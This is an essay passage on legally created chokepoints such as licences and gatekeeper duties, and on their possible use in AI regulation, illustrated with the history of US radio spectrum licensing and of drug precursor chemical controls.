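# Legally created chokepoints and their use in AI regulation

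## What a legally created chokepoint is and what it needs to hold

A legally created chokepoint is a step that the law requires everyone in an activity to go through. Examples include broadcasting licences, registers of approved suppliers and banks' identity checks on new customers. Governments use these chokepoints when an activity has too many participants to monitor individually and no natural chokepoint. Lawmakers and researchers now propose them for artificial intelligence, where the likely points of control include firms that rent out computing power and developers of the largest models.

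Two ways of controlling travel illustrate the idea. In the first, a guard collects a toll on the only bridge over a river, and the river stops anyone who refuses to pay. In the second, there is no river. The government bans crossing an open plain without a permit and sets up a hut where travellers can apply for one. A law-abiding trader goes to the hut, but a smuggler can walk past it half a mile away. The permit matters to the smuggler only if he faces consequences on the far side, such as a patrol or a market town whose merchants lose their own right to trade if they buy from anyone without a permit.

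A physical bottleneck is a scarce input or route that an activity cannot do without, whatever the law, such as the only bridge over a river. A legally created chokepoint is a control point that people pass only because the law requires it, such as a hut where travellers must get a permit. If both the bridge toll and the permit rule were repealed, travellers would still cross the bridge but would ignore the hut. The river makes the toll easier to enforce, while the permit rule depends on arrangements that lawmakers have to design, fund and maintain. The main threat to these arrangements is bypass, which means carrying on the activity without passing the control point.

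Many real controls combine a chokepoint that already exists with one created by law. Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so a government with authority over those companies or their suppliers has something close to a physical chokepoint. Suppose it then requires every data centre operator that rents out such chips to identify its customers. That check exists only because of the statute, but scarcity makes it more effective, since customers who object have few other places to rent. As chips spread to more owners, scarcity helps less and the control depends more on the law itself. Evidence that the scarce input is under control is therefore weak evidence that the legal extension will hold.

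### Bans, taxes and lawsuits

A chokepoint leaves an activity open to those who pass it, whereas a ban closes the activity to everyone. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016), a study of American administrative law, places permits between exemption, where nobody needs permission, and prohibition, where nobody can get it. It defines a permit by six elements: a statute gives the power, an administrative agency exercises it, the agency has discretion, courts can review the decision, the decision is a positive grant of permission, and the statute would otherwise forbid the act. Discretion is especially important, because an office that has to accept every completed form cannot stop anybody. Its register fails the six-part test, even though the US Administrative Procedure Act counts registrations and certificates as licences.

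Permits vary a good deal in how much they stop. Under what Biber and Ruhl call a specific permit, an activity is "prohibited until permitted". The applicant files extensive paperwork, officials assess it and negotiate terms, and the applicant waits for an order. Under a general permit, the agency approves a whole class of activity in advance, and people go ahead, sometimes after filing a notice and sometimes without telling anyone. Officials can still step in, but they have to notice the problem first. Only the specific permit is a chokepoint in the full sense, and it is expensive. Much of the expense is fixed, so it weighs most on small firms, and a firm that already holds a permit finds renewal easier than a newcomer finds a first application. Biber and Ruhl conclude that individual scrutiny is justified where the possible harm or benefit of each activity is large enough.

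A tax raises the price of an activity but lets anyone who pays continue. A bridge toll does the same, but a bridge is useful for control because a guard can also turn particular travellers back. Taxes suit harms that grow steadily with each unit sold. They are poor at separating one dangerous buyer from a thousand harmless ones, because all pay the same rate.

Ordinary liability applies after the harm, when a victim sues and the injurer pays. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares it with regulation on four counts: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for all the harm, whether they might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Suppose a firm with assets of 1 million uses a process that could do 100 million of damage. A court can collect at most 1 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the firm far too little reason to be careful,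 and even less if victims cannot trace the damage to the firm. Both problems favor checking people before they act. Knowledge often favors liability, since the firm may understand its process much better than the official reading its application. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) formally models the weaknesses of both instruments and finds that using them together is generally better than relying on either alone. A chokepoint therefore doesn't need to replace fines and lawsuits, and it usually relies on them, as the arithmetic below shows.

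### Kraakman's gatekeepers

Someone has to operate the control point. For a licence this is usually an agency, but governments often give the job to private firms. The standard account of when they should comes from the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Kraakman asked when the law should penalise people who neither committed a wrong nor were its main beneficiaries, but could have prevented it. The examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people without the right to work. All of them can withhold cooperation that a wrongdoer needs.

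Kraakman set four conditions for imposing such a duty, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in full in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. First, there must be serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter. Second, private incentives for gatekeepers to prevent it must be missing or too weak. Third, gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whichever other suppliers they could turn to. Fourth, legal rules must be able to get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also took into account the burdens on innocent third parties, such as the friction that suspicion causes between a gatekeeper and its honest clients.

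The first two conditions concern whether a gatekeeper is worth having, and the other two whether one will work. Reliability is the hardest condition to meet. Kraakman (1998) stressed in a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, that success against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around honest gatekeepers". Nine careful accountants do little to prevent misconduct if wrongdoers can hire a tenth who will sign anything.

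Gatekeepers also differ in what they do. Zittrain takes three roles from Kraakman's article. A whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities, a bouncer refuses people on simple grounds, and a chaperone knows the client well enough to watch and influence what the client does over time. While a bouncer can work from a list, the chaperone role is costly and hard to extend to millions of customers because it requires judgement and a long relationship.

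Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, is much less confident that the approach is worthwhile. Gatekeepers may work harder at escaping blame than at preventing wrongdoing. Their income comes from the clients they are supposed to watch, and when several gatekeepers handle one transaction, their duties can overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. Tuch thinks gatekeeper liability is justified only if combining it with direct liability for the wrongdoers deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which is very hard to establish. The objection is strong against adding gatekeepers to corporate fraud law, where prosecutors can usually find the company and the company has money. It is weaker where the wrongdoers are anonymous, abroad or penniless, because direct liability is then a poor alternative.

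### The argument in six premises

Kraakman mostly dealt with relationships that markets had already produced. Companies, for example, hired accountants long before anyone thought of using accountants to enforce the law. A government building a chokepoint often has to create the relationship as well, for instance by banning sales of a chemical to unregistered buyers. More can go wrong in that case, and the argument that such a control will work needs six premises.

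1. **Power to refuse.** Someone has legal authority to say no to an applicant, and to withdraw permission later.
2. **Placement.** The control sits at a stage of the supply chain that officials can supervise and that people cannot easily skip.
3. **Coverage.** The legal definition of what needs permission keeps up with the substitutes that people switch to.
4. **Cost of exclusion.** Anyone who stays outside the system loses something worth having.
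5. **Duty to check.** Buyers, banks or other counterparties must confirm that the person they deal with is registered or licensed.
6. **Gatekeeper incentives.** The people who check have reason to do it well, without waving everyone through and without turning away everyone who looks like trouble.

If all six are true, most people who want to evade the control will find it easier to comply or give up, and the activity will change.

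A legally created chokepoint first needs the power to refuse, because without it the chokepoint is only a register. For example, a radio regulator that could not deny licences could only list the stations that interfere with one another.

Placement and coverage both concern whether people can bypass the control, as they did with file sharing. Early internet services ran through companies that carried, hosted or indexed other people's material, and courts could make those companies remove it. Zittrain describes how newer peer-to-peer software, which links users' computers directly, cut out these companies and often left no central website for a court to shut down. Zittrain expected the parties who lost those control points to press next for duties on software developers, who might have to write programs that someone could alter or disable after sale. A control that lawmakers placed correctly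 can fail in this way years later because engineers remove the stage where it sat.

How much exclusion harms a firm depends on how much it needs the party excluding it. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, contrasts two arrangements involving Facebook. A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and Facebook could respond by hiring a different one. Facebook has more power than that auditor when it polices the developers who build apps for its platform, because a developer it cuts off may have no business left. Van Loo finds the same pattern where the oil company BP must audit the operators of offshore platforms. Regulators should therefore give the checking to whichever party the other needs more. Van Loo warns, however,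 that a poorly designed arrangement would give the firms that do the checking wide authority with no accountability.

Gatekeepers do not automatically have good incentives. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) argues that a rational firm treats its reputation like any other asset and will run it down whenever the fees on offer exceed the loss. Partnoy is responding to an older view that reputation is incentive enough, because an auditor who certifies frauds soon has a worthless signature. He adds that gatekeepers in the financial markets had screened their clients very badly over the preceding decade.

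Liability can also backfire by discouraging firms from checking for wrongdoing. Zittrain recounts two American cases from the 1990s in which people sued online services over defamatory posts by users. CompuServe won because the court considered it a passive conduit. Prodigy lost because it screened its message boards to keep them suitable for families, and the court therefore treated it as an editor. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision by statute in 1996. Kraakman's survey, drawing on work by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, reports that the same problem arises inside companies. A firm that is liable for every crime of its staff may avoid looking for crimes, since whatever it finds can help convict it. One remedy is to penalise the firm only for failing to take reasonable steps, which rewards looking but invites argument over how much looking was enough. Partnoy prefers strict liability,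 under which the auditor pays regardless of fault, because courts then need no costly inquiry into how careful the auditor was.

Tuch supports a third remedy, granting immunity to gatekeepers who report their suspicions, but finds it hard to set the immunity's scope. An underwriter, the bank that brings a company's shares to market, might report a doubt about the company. If the immunity is narrow, the report may serve as proof that the underwriter had seen a warning sign and should have investigated further, so reporting increases its risk of liability. If the immunity is broad, the underwriter has little reason to keep investigating after it reports.

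### The evader's arithmetic

The premises work through a comparison that each would-be evader can make. Complying is the cheaper course when

$$C < B + pF + L$$

Here *C* is the cost of complying, *B* the cost of the bypass, *p* the chance of getting caught, *F* the fine, and *L* the value of the access that the evader loses by staying outside. Suppose compliance costs 100, the bypass costs 40, and an evader runs a 10% chance of a fine of 300. The expected fine is 30, so evasion costs 70 in total and is cheaper than compliance. If the law then requires buyers to check for a licence, and the evader loses 100 in sales as a result, evasion costs 170 and compliance is cheaper, even though the chance of getting caught hasn't changed. The table shows some variations, with the cost of compliance fixed at 100.

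| Situation | Bypass | Expected fine | Lost access | Cost of evading | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 40 | 30 | 0 | 70 | Evade |
| Buyers must check | 40 | 30 | 100 | 170 | Comply |
| Nobody checks, fine of 900 | 40 | 90 | 0 | 130 | Comply |
| Nobody checks, fine of 900, evader can pay only 200 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 | Evade |
| Buyers must check, evader sells them only 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 | Evade |

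Heavy fines can replace a duty to check, but only against people who have the money to pay them. If an evader has only 200 to lose and the chance of detection is 10%, no fine is enough to deter them. This is a numerical example of Kraakman's first condition and of Shavell's point about injurers who cannot pay. The last row represents the small trader in Biber and Ruhl's discussion of fixed costs, who faces the full cost of compliance and has little business to lose by not complying.

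Buyers' checks don't have to be perfect either. Without checks, the evader saves 30 by evading, so complying becomes cheaper once evasion loses it more than 30 in sales. If the sales at stake total 100, buyers who account for more than 30% of them have to turn the evader away. If fewer do, evasion remains cheaper and the statutory duty to check has no effect.

Because the terms are added together, a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Better placement and wider coverage raise the cost of the bypass. Lost access depends on both the cost of exclusion and the duty to check, so it is zero if either is missing. The power to refuse and the gatekeepers' incentives are not in the sum, but they determine whether compliance stops wrongdoing. If a gatekeeper approves every application for a fee of 5, wrongdoers will comply and carry on as before.

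A known trafficker, the kind of person a control most needs to stop, will not be given a licence and so cannot choose to comply. That person instead compares the cost of evading the control with what the activity is worth. If it is worth 150, an evasion cost of 170 will deter them, but a cost of 70 will not. If it is worth 500, neither will. A chokepoint can therefore make a whole industry of ordinary firms comply and still miss the few buyers who prompted the law. The formula also assumes that people know the odds and care only about the average outcome, which is true of many businesses but not of fanatics.

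### When a control has held

A control holds if it produces a lasting change in the activity it targets. Registrations, filed reports and even convictions show what officials and firms have done, but they can all increase while the activity goes on as before. Zittrain's history has two examples. A 1997 American statute let prosecutors charge people who wilfully shared copyrighted works online even if they made no money from it, but enforcement got no more money or priority, and copying did not return to its earlier level. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, but the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution or use of such software.

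The word "lasting" excludes a dip that ends when evaders find a new route, and the "activity" must include substitutes. If a rule halves sales of one chemical while sales of a near relative double, the rule has moved the trade. A fair test also compares the result with what would have happened without the control. This is often the hardest part to establish, because a market that was already falling can make a useless rule look effective. Whether a control's benefits outweighed its harms is a separate question. A control that holds may still shut out honest people, as Kraakman recognises by making an allowance for innocent third parties.

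### Terms from AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which no programmer writes by hand. The developer sets them through training, which means running huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer a question or do a task, and each use takes a tiny fraction of the processing power, or compute, that training does. Some developers keep their weights on their own machines and sell access, so they can cut a customer off. Others publish their weights. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. An agent is a system in which a model carries out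 a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, with little or no human approval.

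## The power to refuse a licence: radio spectrum

From 1912 the United States required a licence for any radio station whose signals crossed a state line, but until 1927 no official could lawfully refuse one to a qualified applicant. That year Congress kept the licence requirement and added the power to refuse, so early radio is a fairly direct test of the first premise.

Two stations in the same area that transmit on the same frequency, or on frequencies too close together, garble each other's signals. The usable range of frequencies, called the spectrum, is therefore scarce, which gave the government a reason to control radio. But the spectrum has no physical entrance that can be closed, as a bridge does. Anyone with a transmitter can broadcast on an occupied frequency and spoil it for everyone else, so the government could control access only through law.

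### A licence that officials had to issue

The Radio Act of 1912, reprinted in full in *Radio Laws of the United States* (Lewis, 1931), made it a crime to operate a station without a licence, punishable by a fine of up to $500 and possible loss of the equipment. The licence stated the station's wavelength and hours, and the Secretary of Commerce and Labor could revoke it "for cause". These controls looked strong, but Congress wrote them with ships and telegraph stations in mind, and those had frequencies to spare. Regular broadcasting to the public began only in 1920.

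Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, tried to use the licence to limit interference. Intercity Radio, which sent wireless telegrams between New York and other cities, needed a new licence after its old one expired in November 1921. Hoover refused because he could find no wavelength on which the company would not interfere with other stations. The company sued and won. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (Van Orsdel, 1923), a federal appeals court held that the Secretary could choose the wavelength likely to cause least interference, but had "no discretion whatever" over whether to issue the licence. The opinion quoted the House committee behind the 1912 bill, which had described the licence as "an enumeration of the wireless stations" and compared it to the papers issued to some 25,000 merchant ships. A register of AI models would be the same kind of list if its keeper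 had to accept every entry.

Hoover regulated radio for three more years with the powers he had left. The department widened the broadcasting band to 96 channels, made stations share channels by the hour, and left new applications pending. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States*, the country had almost 600 stations by November 1925, and another 175 applicants were waiting. Every channel had at least one station on it.

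The second case removed most of the Secretary's remaining power. Zenith, a radio manufacturer, had a licence to broadcast near Chicago on Thursday nights from 10 to midnight, and then only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. In December 1925 Zenith broadcast at other times and on a wavelength it had no permission to use. The government prosecuted, and Wilkerson (1926), in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, found for the company. He held that the Secretary could not add to the regulations Congress had written into the Act. Congress had also given the Secretary no test for dividing time between two stations, and Wilkerson doubted that the Constitution would let an official decide such a matter at will and then treat disobedience as a crime. The Act set its own $100 penalty for breaking its regulations, so prosecutors could not charge the same conduct under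 the general offence, which carried a larger fine.

After *Zenith* a station still needed a licence but could largely ignore its conditions. The power to revoke was not much help either, because a station that lost its licence could probably have applied for another, which the Secretary would have had to issue under *Intercity*.

### The breakdown of 1926

Hoover did not appeal. He asked acting Attorney General William Donovan for an opinion. On 8 July 1926, Donovan advised that the Secretary had no authority to regulate any station's frequency, power or hours. The next day Hoover gave up control and asked the stations to regulate themselves.

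They did not. The U.S. Supreme Court counted almost 200 new stations between then and 23 February 1927, when the new Radio Act became law. Existing stations also moved to better frequencies, raised their power and broadcast for longer. The Court wrote that "with everybody on the air, nobody could be heard." In December 1926, a magazine reported that about 75 new stations had started so far and about as many stations had changed wavelength, so existing stations contributed to the problem as well as new ones.

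These figures measure entry and movement, and are of little use for judging how much listeners lost. Radio sales provide a rough check on that loss. Americans spent $506 million on radio sets and parts in 1926, $426 million in 1927 and $651 million in 1928. A fall and recovery of that size is consistent with accounts of ruined reception, but most of 1927 came after the new Act, and other things also affect radio sales.

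The Radio Act of 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission of five members. It could assign each station's frequency, power and hours, and it could grant or refuse a licence according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Wilkerson had found no such test in the 1912 Act. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this vague test in 1943, partly because technical criteria could not settle every case. If two applicants wanted the same frequency and both had the money and skill to run a station, the commission needed some other ground for choosing between them. Licences ran for limited periods and conferred no ownership, so broadcasters had to keep applying for renewal. In 1934 Congress transferred these powers to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which still holds them.

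### Hazlett's reading and the replies

In the usual account, the breakdown proved that radio needed a regulator with discretion. The economist Ronald Coase disputed this in 1959, arguing that Congress had made a mistake because owners could have bought and sold frequencies as they do land. Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, agrees with Coase about the remedy but denies that anyone made a mistake. In his view, officials and broadcasters understood property rights in frequencies because they were already trading them.

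Hazlett's evidence for this trade is good. Hoover's department assigned frequencies on a broadly first-come basis and let the buyer of a station take over its frequency. The *Chicago Tribune* bought a station with its licence for $50,000 in 1924. When the Chicago Federation of Labor asked for a free licence instead, the department replied in January 1926 that every frequency was taken, and a witness told Congress that year that the federation would have to pay $250,000 to buy one on the market. In September 1926 the telephone company AT&T sold the New York station WEAF to the Radio Corporation of America for $1 million, including $800,000 for the frequency. This sale took place during the breakdown, and a buyer who expected the disorder to last would hardly have paid so much for a frequency that any newcomer could occupy.

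State courts were also beginning to protect these places. In the *Oak Leaves* case, in the autumn of 1926, the *Tribune*'s station, WGN, sued a Chicago rival that had moved to a neighbouring frequency. The rival argued that a gap of 40 kilocycles was enough and that listeners' poor receivers caused the remaining noise. The judge sided with WGN because it had used its frequency first and built an audience there. He ordered the rival to stay at least 50 kilocycles away (Moss and Fein, *Radio Regulation Revisited*, 2003).

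Congress then closed off this route with a resolution of 8 December 1926, also in Lewis, which limited broadcasting licences to 90 days and required every applicant to sign a waiver of any claim to a wavelength based on earlier use. The 1927 Act repeated that stations could use channels but not own them. The waiver is probably the best single piece of evidence against Coase's version, because lawmakers who had never thought of private ownership would have had no reason to demand it.

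Hoover had wanted a "public interest" licence since the early 1920s, and later wrote that "the very success of the voluntary system" had made Congress slow to act. Hazlett argues that Hoover let the system fail in order to get his law. The law protected the large broadcasters from new competitors and gave politicians influence over what stations put on the air.

Moss and Fein agree that Hazlett has disproved the mistake theory, but they don't accept that self-interest explains the result. They find that members of Congress worried constantly about a few companies controlling a new and powerful means of political persuasion. Newspapers worried them less because anyone could start another, whereas the number of frequencies seemed fixed. A market in frequencies might have solved the problem of interference and still left very few companies in control of broadcasting. Moss and Fein concede that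 such arguments could have hidden selfish aims, but see little evidence of this in the legislative debates.

Hazlett (2014), a sequel to the 1990 article, answers that Congress re-enacted the whole 1927 law in 1934, which is evidence of what it wanted. By then lawmakers had watched the commission at work for seven years, so an innocent mistake is even less likely. The re-enactment is less useful for deciding between Hazlett's explanation and Moss and Fein's, because a Congress that feared private control of radio would also have kept the law.

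The claim that Hoover sabotaged his own system is the weakest part of the case, because it rests mainly on his motive and his failure to appeal. An appeal might well have failed, because the Attorney General had advised in 1912 that the Act gave the Secretary no general power to regulate, and Hoover had already lost once in court.

Kirkpatrick (2011), in *Regulation before Regulation*, adds that towns were also making their own rules, so the choice was never only between a federal commission and private owners. In 1923, Atchison, Kansas, a town of 12,600, banned unnecessary electrical interference within the city limits. Courts later treated practically all radio as interstate commerce and struck down local measures. Kirkpatrick thinks they did so too readily, since many stations were weak and local. A town could regulate local sources of interference, such as a sparking motor, but had no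 authority over a powerful station in another state.

Whichever reading is right, reception got worse when nobody could keep a newcomer off an occupied frequency. Under Hazlett's property system, owners could also have kept newcomers off, by going to court. That system suits a problem like interference, where the victim knows who is causing the damage and has a financial reason to sue. It would not help a government that wanted to examine applicants before they started, because an owner can sell to anyone who pays.

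### What discretion cost

The new commission quickly forced about 200 stations off the air, out of 732 operating in March 1927, according to Hazlett's 2017 article *Herbert Hoover's Radio Malware Turns 90*. Roughly the same number had started broadcasting during the breakdown, but the commission did not simply remove the newest stations. Most of those it closed were non-profit, and their owners included universities, cities and labour unions. The commission preferred commercial stations with broad entertainment to what it called "propaganda stations", so a power that Congress had justified as a remedy for interference also influenced what people could hear.

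Hazlett also accuses the regulator of holding back new technology to benefit existing firms. His main example is FM radio, which Edwin Armstrong invented in 1933 and which gave clearer sound than AM. The FCC set aside a band for FM in 1940. In 1945, after NBC and CBS petitioned for a change, it moved FM to other frequencies, citing a risk of atmospheric interference that most experts rejected. The move made every existing FM transmitter and receiver obsolete. FM's audience did not overtake AM's until 1979, though some of the delay was due to the war, which stopped production of FM sets.

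Mobile phones had a similar history. According to a Hoover Institution review of Hazlett's book *The Political Spectrum*, AT&T proposed a cellular service in 1947, but the FCC did not assign frequencies for one until 1982. The review blames the commission for decades of delay. It also cites a 1991 study which concluded that cellular phones could have been working by 1973 if decisions had been prompt, which would put the avoidable delay at about a decade. Idle spectrum is easier to document. In 2017 American television still occupied 49 channels, as much bandwidth as the two largest mobile networks combined, although most viewers had long since moved to cable, satellite or the internet. The FCC itself estimated that moving frequencies to a new use took between 6 and 13 years.

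It is harder to show that incumbents caused all this. A standard example of incumbent influence is the commission's decision in 1927 not to widen the AM band, which spared existing stations much competition. Moss and Lackow re-examine that decision in *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics* because they think economists have tended to infer the history from the theory. Other businesses wanted the same outcome. ProMarket notes that radio manufacturers had a stake in the old band because their receivers could not tune to stations outside it. These businesses may have mattered as much to the decision as the existing stations did.

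Since 1994 the FCC has auctioned many licences, as Coase proposed. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Coase*, call competitive bidding the default for wireless licences and estimate that it has averted about $17 billion in losses to the US economy. The FCC still refuses every bidder except the winner, but its officials lose most of their say over who deserves a licence. A regulator can use auctions to ration something scarce. If it is worried that a particular applicant is dangerous, an auction might still give that applicant the licence for bidding the most.

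### Why radio licences are hard to evade

Despite these faults, the licence kept stations on their assigned frequencies and made unlicensed broadcasting marginal, which the 1912 version could not do. The power to refuse was necessary for this, but radio also has physical features that make a refusal unusually easy to enforce.

A broadcaster cannot hide from the authorities and still reach the public. Listeners have to know where to tune, and an inspector with a directional aerial can trace any signal strong enough for them to hear. An evader who broadcasts from one place for long is therefore almost certain to be caught. Even Hoover's department, with its doubtful legal powers, could trace stations. When the Los Angeles station of the evangelist Aimee Semple McPherson strayed from its assigned frequency in the 1920s, the department shut it down. McPherson telegraphed Hoover, telling him to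 call off his "minions of Satan", and then went back to the assigned frequency.

Licensed stations also do much of the monitoring without pay. They lose listeners when an intruder broadcasts on or near their frequency, so they notice quickly and complain, as WGN did in 1926. Few other licensing systems have this advantage. For example, a company that obeys the rules on chemical sales may never learn that a competitor is breaking them.

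The 1927 Act let the commission regulate the apparatus that stations used. In 1968 Congress added a second control further up the supply chain by giving the FCC authority over the manufacture, import and sale of devices that could cause interference. A manufacturer or importer now generally has to show that a transmitter meets technical limits before putting it on the market. This process, called equipment authorisation, is much cheaper than inspecting millions of devices in people's homes, because a few thousand firms make or import them and a non-compliant model can lose access to every legitimate shop at once.

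However, authorisation covers the device, not its owner. It keeps badly made transmitters out of shops, but a shop can generally sell an approved one without asking whether the buyer has a broadcasting licence. Cheap transmitters are also easy to order from abroad. Authorisation therefore prevents a great deal of accidental interference but does much less to stop people who intend to broadcast illegally.

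### Pirate stations

Britain found in the 1960s that detecting unlicensed broadcasters is of little use without jurisdiction over them. Radio Caroline and other stations broadcast pop music openly to large audiences from disused sea forts and from ships anchored outside British territorial waters. The ordinary licensing law did not apply to a ship under a foreign flag on the high seas.

Parliament targeted the stations' links to the shore. The Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967 made it a crime for British subjects to work on the stations, and for people in Britain to supply them with goods, transport or recorded programmes, or to advertise on them. The maximum penalty was two years in prison. An advertiser with an office in London had far more to lose than a disc jockey on a ship, and without advertisers the stations had almost no income. Most of them closed by the time the Act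 took effect in mid-August.

The BBC launched its own pop station, Radio 1, that September. This makes the Act's long-term effect harder to judge, because listeners now had a legal substitute, but it cannot explain the closures in August. Radio Caroline kept broadcasting with supplies from the Netherlands, where the British Act did not apply, until its Dutch suppliers towed both ships away in March 1968 over unpaid bills. It returned in the 1970s and broadcast from the sea, with interruptions, until 1990, even though the Netherlands passed a similar law in 1974. The Act had ended offshore radio as a business, but one station with committed staff and little need for profit could keep broadcasting despite it.

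Pirate broadcasters on land are within the law's reach, but they have little to lose. A station needs only a transmitter, an aerial and a roof. If inspectors seize the equipment, the operator can replace it cheaply and start again at another address. Raising fines does little to deter operators who already could not pay them.

The American PIRATE Act of 2020 (Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement) raised the maximum fine to $100,000 a day and $2 million in total, with later adjustments for inflation. Its wording matters more than the higher fine, because it covers anyone who knowingly "does or causes or suffers to be done" any pirate broadcasting, including a landlord who lets a station stay on the roof. The FCC writes to property owners when it traces a signal to their building, which makes it hard for them to claim later that they did not know. If a landlord collects $6,000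 a year for the use of a roof on a building worth $1 million, a 5% chance of losing a tenth of the building's value costs $5,000 on average, nearly the whole rent. The landlord can end that risk by evicting the station.

The Act also orders the FCC to sweep the five worst-affected radio markets every year and to return within six months to check whether the stations have stayed off the air. The second visit is sensible because a pirate can easily reopen. In 2023 the commission fined two brothers about $2.3 million for running an unlicensed station in Queens, New York. The fine shows how far the penalties have risen, but not how much the government will collect or how many other stations closed as a result. Unlicensed stations still broadcast in New York, Miami and other large cities, often in languages that licensed stations there rarely use. Their operators would generally have to buy an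 existing station to get a full-power licence, because the commercial frequencies in those cities are already taken.

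## Where in the supply chain to place the control: drug precursor chemicals

Illegal drug laboratories give off no signal that inspectors can trace, and their customers have no reason to complain to the authorities. Since the late 1980s governments have therefore tried to control illegal drugs through the chemicals that producers need. Many of these chemicals are also used lawfully in products and processes such as medicines, plastics and water treatment, so banning them would be expensive. They pass through manufacturers, importers, wholesalers and shops before reaching a user. Lawmakers have tried controls at nearly all of these stages, which makes drug chemicals a good test of the second premise, placement.

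*Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), the most recent systematic review of the evidence, distinguishes two types of chemical. Precursors become part of the drug's final structure. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, found in cold remedies, are precursors of methamphetamine. Essential chemicals help to make the drug without ending up in it, as potassium permanganate does for cocaine and acetic anhydride for heroin. The term "precursor control" usually covers both.

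A producer who loses access to a chemical can give up, find a replacement, or smuggle or steal the original. Replacing, smuggling and stealing all take time and money, so supply should fall for a while and prices should rise. Whether the effect lasts depends on how good the replacement is.

### Wholesale records and pharmacy limits

A wholesale control applies to firms that make, import, export or distribute a chemical in bulk. The US Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, which took effect in late 1989, required these firms to keep records of their transactions, report suspicious ones, and give at least 15 days' notice of large imports or exports. Officials could also inspect the records, suspend shipments and disqualify customers (Giommoni 2024, *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*). Later rules required distributors of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine to register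 with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

A retail control applies at the pharmacy counter. From 2006, federal law limited each customer to 3.6 grams of ephedrine or pseudoephedrine a day. Shops had to keep the products behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check photo identification, and write each buyer's name and address in a logbook. Oregon and Mississippi also required a prescription.

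A wholesaler has relatively few customers, so an unfamiliar one who orders chemicals by the drum stands out. A pharmacist can't easily tell a drug producer buying a single packet of cold medicine from a customer with a cold. Producers can also hire groups of people to buy small amounts from many shops, a practice known as smurfing, so that no purchase exceeds the legal limit.

Controlling methamphetamine precursors at the wholesale stage has another advantage. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg point out in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013) that making ephedrine or pseudoephedrine takes a complex, large-scale industrial process. The few factories that can do it are close to a physical bottleneck, and a wholesale rule adds a legal check near it. Once the chemical is in cold tablets, thousands of shops sell it.

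### The record of 37 interventions

Giommoni and colleagues found 26 studies that met their standards, published between 2003 and 2023 and covering 37 interventions. They judged 14 interventions effective and 23 ineffective. Five of the 10 wholesale rules worked, compared with seven of the 25 retail rules. The other two interventions closed companies that had diverted chemicals to drug producers, and both worked.

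These shares are only weak evidence for placing control high in the supply chain. If wholesale and retail rules were equally effective, a gap at least this wide in favour of wholesale would still appear by chance about one time in five. The review also probably counts one fall in hospital admissions as two successes. A federal act on ephedrine tablets took effect in August 1995, within months of a large supplier's closure, and different studies credit each event with roughly halving methamphetamine admissions to Californian hospitals. That act also had both wholesale and retail provisions, so it is hard to assign to either group.

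The reviewers also don't apply a uniform standard for success. They treat a 1992 rule on two acids used in cocaine production as a failure, although the amount of cocaine seized fell by 29% and they elsewhere read a fall in seizures as a sign of reduced supply. Yet four of their seven retail successes are American state measures whose main measured effect was a fall in the number of laboratories. The comparison between retail and wholesale rules also partly reflects differences between drugs, because the retail rules all concerned methamphetamine, while the wholesale group includes rules for heroin and cocaine.

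Twenty-four of the 26 underlying studies are interrupted time series. Researchers model the trend and seasonal pattern in regular figures, such as monthly hospital admissions, and test whether the level shifts when a rule takes effect. This method cannot separate the rule's effect from the effects of other events at the same time. Better studies also track a drug that the rule did not affect, or compare places that adopted it at different dates. In seven studies, the reviewers still found a high risk that outside events had influenced the results. None of the 26 examined enforcement in depth, so a failed rule may have been badly placed or badly enforced.

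The review gives three reasons for the failures. Some rules covered chemicals that producers were not using. For example, a 2005 American rule on mixtures containing more than 20% acetic anhydride had no visible effect on heroin, probably because producers relied on the pure chemical. Other rules targeted small operations while large ones supplied most of the market. In the remaining cases, suppliers found new sources or routes. Rules on unused chemicals may still have had some effect, because they can close off a substitute before anyone needs it, and a time series would show no change.

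### The 1989 act

The 1989 act covered chemicals for three drugs, and all three markets changed. Giommoni and colleagues collect the results:

| Drug | Price | Purity | Other changes | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | Up 93% | Down 40% | Seizures down 27% | 2 to 5 years |
| Cocaine | Up 36% | Down 4% | Seizures down 28% | 1 to 2 years |
| Methamphetamine | Up | Down 17 percentage points | In California, hospital admissions down 35% and arrests down 44% | Up to 3 years |

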